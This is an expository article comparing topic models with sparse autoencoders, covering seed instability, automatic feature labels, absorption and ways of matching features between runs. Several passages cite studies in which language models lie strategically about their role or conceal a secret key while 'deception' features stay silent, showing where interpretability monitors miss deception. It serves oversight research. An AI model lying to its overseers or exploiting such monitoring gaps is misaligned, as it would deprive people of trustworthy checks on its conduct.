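# What unstable topic models teach about automated concept discovery for AI oversight

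## Topic models, sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

Automated concept discovery uses statistical methods to find recurring patterns in a large body of data that nobody specified beforehand. Social scientists do this with topic models, which describe each document in a collection of texts as a mixture of themes. Researchers who study the inside of AI systems do something similar with the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks those numbers into a few active "features" out of thousands or millions. Another language model then writes a short description, or label, for each feature.

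Automatic feature labels are attractive for AI oversight, the work of checking what an AI system does and why, because they seem to offer evidence that does not depend on the system's own explanations. But training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce a different set of features. Social scientists had already encountered this problem with topic models.

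Suppose a reviewer has to judge whether a model answered honestly in a safety test. The tool lists a feature labelled "deception" as active during the answer. A colleague retrains the SAE on the same data, changing only the seed (the number that fixes the random choices), and the second run contains no such feature. The second run may have spread the same activity over several features with other labels, or the first run's feature may have appeared only because of the seed. The label may also have been wrong from the start, in which case the reviewer can learn little about deception from either run.

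The case is invented, but it is based on real findings. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Only 30% of the features were shared across different random seeds. Even a feature with a good label did not always have a counterpart in another run. In a smaller SAE, they found a feature labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", whose label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The feature paired with it in the other run was almost unrelated.

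*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that often fewer than 50% of features stay the same across seeds. An average like this does not answer the reviewer's question about a single feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They found that many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

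### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) describe in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* as a model of how documents are generated. The model is deliberately crude and treats a document as a bag of words, ignoring word order.

Take a vocabulary of five words and two topics. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the topics together form the rows of a matrix called $\beta$:

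| | court | judge | verdict | serve | racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each document also has its own topic proportions, $\theta$, which add up to 1. To generate a document, LDA first draws a length, then draws $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of proportions). For every word position it picks a topic according to $\theta$, and then a word from that topic's row of $\beta$. If a document has $\theta = (0.75, 0.25)$, the chance that any given word is "court" is $0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.35$. In general,

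$$P(\text{word } w \mid \theta) = \sum_k \theta_k \, \beta_{k,w}.$$

The word "court" belongs to both topics here, and a document about a tennis player's lawsuit can draw on both. A plain clustering method would have to put that document in one group or the other.

An analyst has only the finished documents and must infer $\beta$ and $\theta$ from them. Blei and colleagues explain that exact calculation is intractable, so the software starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The analyst chooses the number of topics in advance. The topics come back without names and in no meaningful order, so the law topic might be number 1 in one run and number 2 in the next.

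Analysts usually look at a list of each topic's most probable words. The list for topic 1 would be "court, judge, verdict", and a person would probably call it "law". Blei and colleagues fitted a 100-topic model to 16,000 Associated Press articles and gave some of the topics names such as "Arts", "Budgets" and "Education". The "Education" list begins with school, students, schools, education and teachers, but further down it includes Manigat, Namphy and Haiti. Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy were presidents of Haiti in the 1980s, so the topic also covers some Haitian politics, which the name leaves out. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues write that they use the word "topic" for convenience and make "no epistemological claims" for the quantities behind it. Because a named topic looks like a discovered fact, users of topic models have not always been so careful.

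### Sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token in its context as a long vector of numbers called activations. The entries of this vector are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The idea behind SAEs is that the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations, that there are many more such directions than neurons, and that only a few are in use at any moment. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, presents this idea as a pair of hypotheses about how neural networks store concepts.

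An SAE has two parts. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Each position in $z$ is one feature, and the number there is the feature's activation strength. Each feature also has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. The set of decoder vectors is the SAE's dictionary.

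Training adjusts all of this to make the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small. On its own that goal would let every feature be slightly active all the time, so the designer has to force sparsity. The older way is to add a penalty on the total activation strength:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also pushes every activation strength towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the encoder's $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The designer then chooses the number of active features directly.

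A two-dimensional example shows how the two rules differ. Let the dictionary contain the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$, and let the activation be $(2.2, 1.6)$. The first two vectors rebuild it exactly with strengths 1 and 2, and the first and third rebuild it exactly with strengths 2.2 and 1.6. The penalty is lower for the first solution, because its strengths add up to 3 rather than 3.8. TopK with $k = 2$ does not distinguish between the solutions, since both use two features and leave no error. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and the dictionary is still changing during training, so many near-equal solutions are possible.

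Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature describes. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and reduced the dead share to 7% by changing the training method.

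### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can read 16 million features, so the labelling is automatic. The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues worked on single neurons before SAEs were in wide use. They showed GPT-4 passages that had activated a GPT-2 neuron and asked it for a short explanation. GPT-4 then had to predict, from the explanation alone, how active the neuron would be on each token of other text. The explanation's score was the agreement between predicted and real activity. Across all 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, and according to OpenAI's summary of the project the "vast majority" scored poorly. A follow-up test, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

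SAE features turned out to be easier to describe than neurons, and the same three steps carried over. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give a version that anyone can run:

1. Collect. The software feeds about 10 million tokens of web text through the model and the SAE, and records where each feature is active.
2. Explain. A language model, the explainer, sees 40 short passages on which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. It writes the label.
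3. Score. Another call to a language model, the scorer, sees the label and a fresh set of passages. In the simplest test it has to say which of them activate the feature.

In their worked example, the passages include "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer labels the feature as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. The scorer then has to judge that a new passage containing "We needed to go back" fits the label and that one about frozen pizzas does not. Writing the labels costs around $200 per million features, not including scoring. More recent systems replace the single pass with a loop. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for example, an AI agent proposes several hypotheses about a feature, refines them and ranks the results.

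Each step involves a choice that can change the label. Paulo and colleagues report that labels based only on the passages with the strongest activity tend to be crisp but miss the feature's weaker uses. Labels based on passages spread evenly over the whole range of strengths can be too broad to mean anything. The text sample also affects which features can be labeled. About 15% of the features in one 131,000-feature SAE never became active in their 10 million tokens, so the explainer had nothing to describe. With text closer to the SAE's training data, that figure fell to 1%.

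A score of this kind measures how well the label predicts which passages activate the feature, which may be all anyone wants to know for most features. But readers may take a label like "deception" to mean that the model is deceiving someone, which the pipeline does not test. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for "treacherous turns" in Claude 3 Sonnet. The passages that activated it most include complaints about companies that change their terms once a takeover is complete, and a remark about prosecutors who break their word. A feature that responds to written accounts of betrayal can get an accurate label and a high score even if it plays no role in the model's own conduct. Templeton and colleagues themselves warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

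In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hidden-role game in which the best move is to lie about their team. In a public SAE collection for Google's Gemma models, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive through most of the lies. The study had only 2 to 30 trials per model, and the paper describes its results as preliminary. They would still worry a reviewer who planned to treat an inactive "deception" feature as reassurance.

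### The sparse autoencoder as a topic model

Topic models and SAEs both describe each item as a mixture of a few concepts from a learned list, and the concepts are unlabeled in both. Girrbach and Akata (2026) make this connection mathematical in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*. They define a topic model for vectors instead of words and show that fitting it leads to the SAE's training loss.

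Their model concerns a document's embedding $D$, a vector that summarises the document. As in LDA, the document has topic proportions $\theta$ drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, and it is the sum of many small contributions, each from one topic. Where LDA would draw a word, the continuous topic model draws a direction $w_n$ close to the topic's average direction $\mu_k$, and a strength $\lambda_n$ from a Gamma distribution (a distribution over positive numbers):

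$$D = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n w_n + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average embedding for given proportions is $W\theta$, where the columns of $W$ point along the topic directions. LDA's expected word frequencies are $\beta^\top\theta$, which has the same form.

The derivation then assumes that the contributions become very numerous and individually very small, so that their total stays finite; that every direction drawn for a topic coincides with that topic's average direction; and that the total strengths of the different topics are independent. Only the total amount of each topic in a document then matters. If $s$ is the strength of all topics together and $a_k = s\theta_k$ is the amount of topic $k$, the embedding becomes $D = Wa + \varepsilon$. This is the SAE's decoder, with $a$ as the activation strengths and the columns of $W$ as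 the decoder vectors.

It remains to find $a$ for a given embedding. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable value given both the data and the prior assumptions, and one finds it by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. The noise contributes the squared reconstruction error. The Gamma prior on $s$, with shape $\kappa$ and rate $r$, contributes $rs + (1-\kappa)\log s$, and the Dirichlet prior contributes $\sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$. With $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ set to 1, both logarithms vanish. Because the amounts $a_k$ are never negative and add up to $s$, the remaining term $rs$ equals $r\|a\|_1$:

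$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - Wa\|^2 + r\|a\|_1.$$

Multiplying through by $2\sigma^2$ gives the penalised SAE loss, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2 r$. The argument for TopK is similar but rougher, because the exact estimate would require searching every possible set of active topics, and the encoder instead picks a set of fixed size.

The derivation treats $\theta$ as the proportions actually present in a document, which requires a large $\kappa$, but it then sets $\kappa$ to 1 to obtain the penalty. The match is therefore exact for a simplified version of the model and approximate for the full one. That seems good enough to justify asking about SAEs the questions that people first asked about topic models. An analyst who fits LDA has to infer $\beta$ and $\theta$ together from the documents, just as SAE training has to find the dictionary and the activation strengths together from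 the activations.

Girrbach and Akata go further and conclude that SAE features are themes in the data and should not be expected to be useful for controlling a model. As a practical check, they built topics from SAE features and compared them with eight neural topic models on five text collections. A language model judged the topics by trying to spot an intruder word placed among five words from a topic. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54% of the time for the SAE-based topics and 45% for the best competitor. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. The comparison did not include plain LDA. The result supports the claim that SAE features can serve as coherent themes, but those themes may not reappear in another run.

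### Where the comparison breaks

The most obvious difference is size. A topic model typically has tens or hundreds of topics, while an SAE has thousands to millions of features. Girrbach and Akata had to merge thousands of features into a few hundred groups or fewer before they could compare the two. Size also seems to affect repeatability. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares SAEs trained with different seeds on Google's Gemini. It found matches for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096, and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest also allowed twice as many active features, so size was not the only thing that changed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with 15 features five times and found that 93.3% of features matched on average. An SAE the size of a topic model can thus be quite repeatable, but most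 SAEs used to search for safety-relevant concepts are far bigger.

The number of topics or features also changes how people use the results. An analyst with 100 topics can read every list and notice anything odd. A user of a large SAE searches the labels instead, and there are so many that a search for "deception" is likely to return something. DeLeeuw and colleagues had more than 100 deception-related features to work with.

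In a topic model, a row of $\beta$ describes the whole topic in words, so a reader who doubts the name "Education" can look down the list and find "Haiti". An SAE's decoder vector is a list of numbers that people can't interpret by reading, so they have to rely on example passages and a label. Girrbach and Akata's derivation is also about embeddings of whole documents, whereas SAEs for studying language models usually work on one token at a time. At the token level, "topic proportions" is an odd name for activation strengths, and some features track punctuation or fragments of words, which social scientists would not call themes.

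The last difference favours the SAE: researchers can raise or lower a feature's activation while the language model runs and see how its output changes. An analyst can't do this with a topic, because the documents are already written. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Interventions can also show what a feature does when the passages that activate it do not. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description of the input text predicts when it is active.

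Some researchers build this test into the definition of a concept. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. The model under study holds a secret key and either reveals or conceals it. The experimenters shifted one feature at a time by five times its original strength. Regardless of its label, a feature counted as a deception feature only if the model switched from one behaviour to the other. They collected 112 such features.

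Interventions have had mixed results. DeLeeuw and colleagues could stop a Llama model from mentioning bananas by turning down a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts", but turning the features labelled as deception down or up did not stop it from lying about its role. Girrbach and Akata's reading would roughly predict this, since removing a theme should remove talk about the theme without changing conduct. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest instead that the labels may be wrong, or that strategic lying may depend on activity that no single feature captures. The steering method may also be at fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work in which steering with SAE features did worse than simply prompting the model, and worse than steering with a direction computed from the difference between two sets of average activations. For the reviewer, an intervention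 that changes the behaviour in the expected way counts for more than a high label score, but a failed intervention is much harder to interpret.

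## Why runs on the same data disagree

When the reviewer's colleague retrained the SAE, only the random starting values changed. They can affect the result because the software improves them only until further small changes no longer help. In some problems, every set of starting values leads to the same answer, but this is not true of topic models or SAEs.

### One peak or many

Fitting a single normal distribution (a bell curve) to some numbers is a problem with one answer. Suppose the curve has a known width of 1, so the analyst only has to find its centre $\mu$. The likelihood is the probability of the data for a given $\mu$. Its logarithm, leaving out a constant, is

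$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2.$$

This is an upside-down parabola in $\mu$ with its peak at the average of the data. Any method that keeps moving uphill will reach that peak.

A mixture of two such curves behaves differently. Suppose the numbers form three equally large clumps, at 0, 10 and 21. A simple method assigns each number to the curve with the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its numbers, and repeats. If the centres start at 2 and 20, the middle clump joins the first curve and the centres move to 5 and 21. If they start at 0 and 18, the middle clump joins the second curve and the centres move to 0 and 15.5. In both cases the method then stops, because no clump moves to the other curve. The first solution fits better. With one number per clump, its squared errors add up to 50, compared with 60.5 for the second. But any small shift of the centres makes the second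 solution worse, so a search that relies on small improvements cannot leave this local optimum.

LDA has the same structure with many more unknowns. Without the Dirichlet prior, which adds some terms, the fitting alternates between two steps:

1. Divide each word $w$ in document $d$ among the topics, using the current guesses. Topic $k$ gets the share $\theta_{d,k}\,\beta_{k,w} / \sum_j \theta_{d,j}\,\beta_{j,w}$.
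2. Recalculate the guesses from those shares. The new $\theta_{d,k}$ is the fraction of document $d$ that went to topic $k$, and the new $\beta_{k,w}$ is the fraction of topic $k$ that consists of word $w$.

Suppose we have three documents of equal length, one containing only the word "tax", one only "bank" and one only "troops". We fit a model with two topics, and every document starts with equal proportions of both. In the first run, topic 1 starts with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three words, and topic 2 with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Topic 1 therefore gets $0.4/(0.4+0.2)$, or 67%, of "bank". That raises both the share of topic 1 in the bank document and the probability of "bank" in topic 1, so in the next round topic 1 gets 78%. The process ends with "tax" and "bank" in topic 1 and "troops" in topic 2.

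In the second run, topic 1 starts with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and topic 2 with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Topic 1 gets only 33% of "bank" in the first round and 22% in the second. It ends with "tax" alone, while topic 2 combines "bank" and "troops". Both runs fit the documents equally well. If the tax document were longer, the second grouping would fit better, but the first would still be a local optimum.

The software can't avoid the problem by starting every topic with the same values. If all topics and all documents started out identical, step 1 would divide every word in the same way and the topics would never separate. Other fitting methods add randomness of their own. In *A Review of Stability in Topic Modeling*, Hosseiny Marani and Baumer point to methods that take random steps throughout the fitting, and to matrix-factorisation methods whose results depend on the order of the documents.

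SAE training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, but a similar feedback occurs. A feature that happens to start near a pattern becomes active on it, and training then moves the feature's decoder vector closer to that pattern. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to local optima, although they add that one might have expected the solutions to overlap more. In the 96 runs by Gerasimov and colleagues, every SAE saw the same data in the same order, so only the starting values could have caused the differences.

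### What the hardness result implies

*Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) proves that finding the topics with the highest likelihood is NP-hard, even when there are only two. A fast method that always found them would also quickly solve a large family of other difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof starts from one of those problems, dividing the points of a network in half while cutting as few links as possible. Each point becomes a word. Many two-word documents contain the same word twice, and the two topics that best fit these documents split the words evenly, with almost all of each word's probability in one topic. Each link adds a document containing the words at its two ends. The likelihood falls with each of these link documents whose words belong to different topics, so the best pair of topics gives the best division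 of the network.

This worst-case result explains why analysts have to use methods without a guarantee, but a particular newspaper archive may be much easier. The same paper gives a fast method that recovers the true topics from enough documents, provided the documents really come from a topic model and each topic has an "anchor word" that occurs in no other topic, as "soccer" might for sport. Finding the best fit to arbitrary documents remains NP-hard even if the topics must have anchor words. *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012) gives a faster version of the anchor-word method that performed about as well as a standard sampling method.

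*A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification* (2014) examined cases in which the topics have no words in common, so every word is an anchor word. The likelihood surface was still very rough for standard methods. The data contain enough information to identify the topics, so the search method seems to be the problem.

Hardness alone does not make runs disagree, because a program that always used the same starting values would return the same imperfect answer every time. The analyst would then never learn that other answers existed.

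### Relabelling and real disagreement

Some differences between runs are harmless. Swapping topics 1 and 2 throughout a model leaves the probability of every document unchanged. A model with $K$ topics has $K!$ equivalent orderings, which is 6 for three topics and about $9 \times 10^{157}$ for a hundred. The features of an SAE can also appear in any order. Feature 4,012 in one run has no special connection to feature 4,012 in another, so software has to match concepts across runs before comparing them.

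SAE features can also be rescaled harmlessly, since doubling a feature's activation strength and halving its decoder vector gives the same reconstruction. The usual training method prevents this by holding every decoder vector at length 1.

Two runs really disagree when no reordering of their topics makes them match. In *TopicCheck*, Chuang, Roberts and colleagues looked for such disagreements among 50 runs of a structural topic model on 13,250 political blog posts. This model is a relative of LDA that can also use information about each document, such as its date. All the runs used the same preprocessing and settings.

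Topics about Barack Obama and John McCain appeared in all 50 runs, and one about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan appeared in 49. Topics about the economy were less consistent. Half of the runs produced one broad economic topic, and the others produced a topic about taxes, a topic about the financial crisis, or both. No run contained all three, and Chuang and colleagues conclude that each run's search had ended in one of two distinct local optima. Topics on global warming and women's rights also appeared in only some runs.

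A researcher who wanted to track how much bloggers wrote about taxes would have had a topic for it in some runs but not in others. A single run would not have revealed this, and the broad topic is sensible enough that the researcher would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Choosing the run with the highest likelihood might not have helped either, because the best-fitting model may not be the most useful one for the research question, as Chuang and colleagues note from earlier work.

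They also compared 32 runs on a second collection, subtitles from over 200,000 hours of US television news. Weather and finance topics reappeared consistently, while topics about particular events, such as Russia's conflict with Ukraine, reappeared less often. They suggest the vocabulary of an unfolding event may be less settled.

### Features that split or absorb one another

Something similar to the economy result happens when an SAE's dictionary grows. A concept with one feature in a small SAE may have several in a larger one, as when a "math" feature splits into "algebra" and "geometry". Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". They do not consider this much of a problem, because a person can easily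 recognise both features.

Chanin and colleagues were more worried about feature absorption. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but on the token "short" it was inactive and a feature for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector had a component in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. When they removed that component, the "short" feature no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

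Absorption happens because of the sparsity requirement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation on the word "short" is their sum. Two separate features, each with strength 1, rebuild it exactly at a total strength of 2. One feature pointing halfway between the directions also rebuilds it exactly, with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Absorption therefore reduces both the sparsity penalty and the number of active features. In a toy model with four true concepts, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only alongside another.

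Even within a single run, a reviewer could rely on a "deception" feature that works on most examples but misses a few because more specific features have absorbed them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

It is less clear whether absorption also explains the differences between seeds. An early blog post from EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose worked, suggested that it might, because each run can end up with a different absorption if several give a similar loss. The later paper by Paulo and Belrose gives evidence against absorption as the main cause. Absorption tends to increase with longer training and with fewer active features, but the overlap between seeds also increased under both conditions. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test may not have suited the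 part of the network they studied.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

A single direction can represent a concept that varies only in degree, but some concepts need more than one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B arranges days, ages, temperatures and colours along curves and surfaces. Days of the week, for example, lie around a circle, which takes two coordinates to describe. Moving an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the arrangement affects what the model does.

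A plane has no natural pair of axes. Any two directions in it that do not lie along the same line form a basis, meaning they can be used as axes to locate every point in the plane. An SAE may learn a different basis with each seed, in which case the features would differ between runs even though both had found the same plane.

A three-dimensional example shows how a comparison can go wrong. Suppose one run has features along the axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has a feature along $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$. The second run's feature lies entirely in the space that the first run's features span. Researchers usually compare decoder vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here the cosine with each axis is

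$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58.$$

Gerasimov and colleagues count two features as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, so this feature would count as new. In two dimensions the diagonal has a cosine of 0.71 and would just count as a match. A specific feature that has absorbed two general concepts of equal size would also count as new, because its cosine with its original direction is only 0.58.

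Training can favour such diagonals. The three axis features rebuild the activation $(1,1,1)$ with a total strength of 3, while the diagonal feature does so with about 1.73. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of this result for activations spread evenly over a sphere. Although the axes already span the whole space, adding any other direction lowers the expected loss if the penalty is not too large.

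That proof covers SAEs with a penalty on total strength, not TopK SAEs. A separate result shows that when an SAE has fewer active features available for a concept than the concept has dimensions, it needs many features, each covering a small region. Bhalla and colleagues call this arrangement tiling. For a three-dimensional concept and one active feature, the lower bound on the number of features quadruples each time the permitted error halves. Bhalla and colleagues also note that many different tilings can cover the same surface equally well. One run might have a feature for Monday and Tuesday where another has one for Tuesday and Wednesday.

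Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Features for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. This shows that basis ambiguity is enough to produce unstable features. As they acknowledge, it does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause, although their measurements on GPT-2 also suggest this cause.

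### The sparsity setting

Runs also tend to differ more when more features are active at once. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ in their TopK SAEs from 32 to 80, the share of features that reappeared in almost no other run rose from 5.3% to 11.8%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at higher $k$. This may be because more active features allow more combinations that rebuild the same activation.

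SAEs with a penalty on total strength were much more repeatable, though their reconstructions were somewhat less accurate. This is compatible with Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that the penalty favours extra directions, because extra directions cause disagreement only if they vary between runs. The penalty can also separate solutions that score equally under TopK, as it did in the earlier two-dimensional example, and this may lead different seeds to the same extra directions.

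An SAE can have too few active features as well as too many. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used a toy model with 50 true concepts, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active features learned the true concepts exactly. With 5, it mixed concepts that tend to occur together, and with 18 it learned other mixtures. The mixtures at 5 follow correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed, so several runs could agree on the same wrong features. Nobody knows the correct number of active features for a real language model.

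A tight limit on active features can also make multidimensional concepts harder to identify. In an artificial test, Dalili and Mahdavi cut the number of active features in an SAE from 64 to 32. The number of features needed to account for 90% of a 16-dimensional concept's representation rose from about 32 to about 647, while the number for a four-dimensional concept stayed near 8.

### The seed and the analyst's choices

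The runs discussed so far differ only in their seed. In practice, two teams will usually also prepare the data differently and ask for a different number of concepts. These choices can change the results as much as the seed can, but an analyst can give reasons for them, while the choice of seed is arbitrary.

Analysts make many choices in preprocessing alone, such as whether to remove punctuation and whether to reduce words to their stems. Seven yes-or-no choices of this kind give $2^7 = 128$ versions of the same texts.

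Chuang and colleagues tested how topics change when rare words are removed, a step most analysts consider minor. They ran a topic model on 2,398 news reports on the rise of China, six times at each of ten removal settings, which left between 1,481 and 124 distinct words. A topic on the Communist Party appeared at every setting. One on the Beijing Olympics was consistent under the default and the mildest extra removal, then disappeared completely. Hong Kong appeared together with Taiwan and Macau when the removal was mild, but more aggressive removal gave a topic about Hong Kong's own status, with terms such as "one country two systems". Repeating the runs let the researchers see whether a topic varied between seeds or only between settings, which they could not have distinguished with a single run at each setting.

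The number of concepts also affects whether runs agree. In the example with three clumps, the runs disagreed about the middle one because the analyst had allowed only two curves. With three curves, the best fit gives each clump its own. For an SAE, the equivalent choice is the dictionary size. The analyst also chooses the training text, the layer and the sparsity rule.

Keeping the seed fixed while changing these choices can hide part of the variation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. In concurrent work, another team had successfully matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection. Paulo and Belrose warn that this success probably depends on the shared seed.

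## Matching concepts between runs

The team that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma Scope first had to decide which feature in one SAE corresponds to which in another. Anyone who repeats a run faces the same task. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose what to compare, such as a topic's word probabilities, a feature's decoder vector or a feature's activations on some text.
2. Choose a measure of how similar two concepts are.
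3. Choose a rule for pairing the concepts of one run with those of another.
4. Set the similarity that a pair must reach to count as a match.
5. Find out how many matches would occur by chance.

### Similarity between topics

Suppose two runs each produce a law topic, with these word probabilities:

| | court | judge | verdict | appeal | racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 ($P$) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
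| Run 2 ($Q$) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

Jaccard overlap compares the top words of each topic as sets. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets, it equals

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The top three words are the same in both runs, so $J = 1$, even though "court" comes first in one list and third in the other. Jaccard overlap ignores the order of the words and everything below the cut-off. It is also easy to misread, because two ten-word lists that share five words have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Hosseiny Marani and Baumer note that a related measure, Dice's coefficient, gives the shared proportion directly, which here is 0.5.

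The measured difference between runs also depends on how many top words are listed for each topic. In *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017) ran LDA with seven topics 100 times on New York Times articles. They pooled the top words of all the topics in each run and measured how much the pools differed, with 0 meaning identical. The average difference was 0.47 with 10 words per topic and 0.23 with 100.

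Rank-biased overlap takes order into account. Let $A_d$ be the share of words that the two lists have in common among their first $d$ words. For lists of $n$ words, the measure is

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{d-1} A_d + p^n A_n.$$

A smaller $p$ gives more weight to the top of the list. *Repeatability is not recovery* (Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) uses ten words and sets $p$ to 0.9 so that the average depth, $1/(1-p)$, is also ten. The same reasoning gives $p = 2/3$ for three words. In the example, the agreement is 0 at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2 and 1 at depth 3, which gives an overlap of 0.56. With $p = 0.9$ the overlap would be 0.855, so it is hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports $p$.

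The remaining measures use all the probabilities. L1 distance adds up the differences:

$$\|P-Q\|_1 = \sum_w |P(w)-Q(w)|.$$

The L1 distance between two topics runs from 0 to 2 and equals 0.6 here. Half the distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one topic into the other, in this case 30%. In a vocabulary of thousands of words, many tiny differences can add up to a large distance between two topics that read alike.

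Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness. It is

$$\cos(P,Q) = \frac{P \cdot Q}{\|P\|\,\|Q\|},$$

which is 0.83 here. Because the formula multiplies probabilities together, the most likely words dominate the result, and disagreement about hundreds of rarer words may barely affect it.

Jensen-Shannon similarity compares each topic with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$D = \tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad \text{JSS} = 1-\sqrt{D}.$$

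Here $D$ is 0.149 and the similarity is 0.61. The measure is sensitive to words that occur in only one of the topics. "Appeal" and "racket" account for two-thirds of $D$ but only a third of the L1 distance. Like the other measures in this group, it treats "judge" and "judges" as unrelated words.

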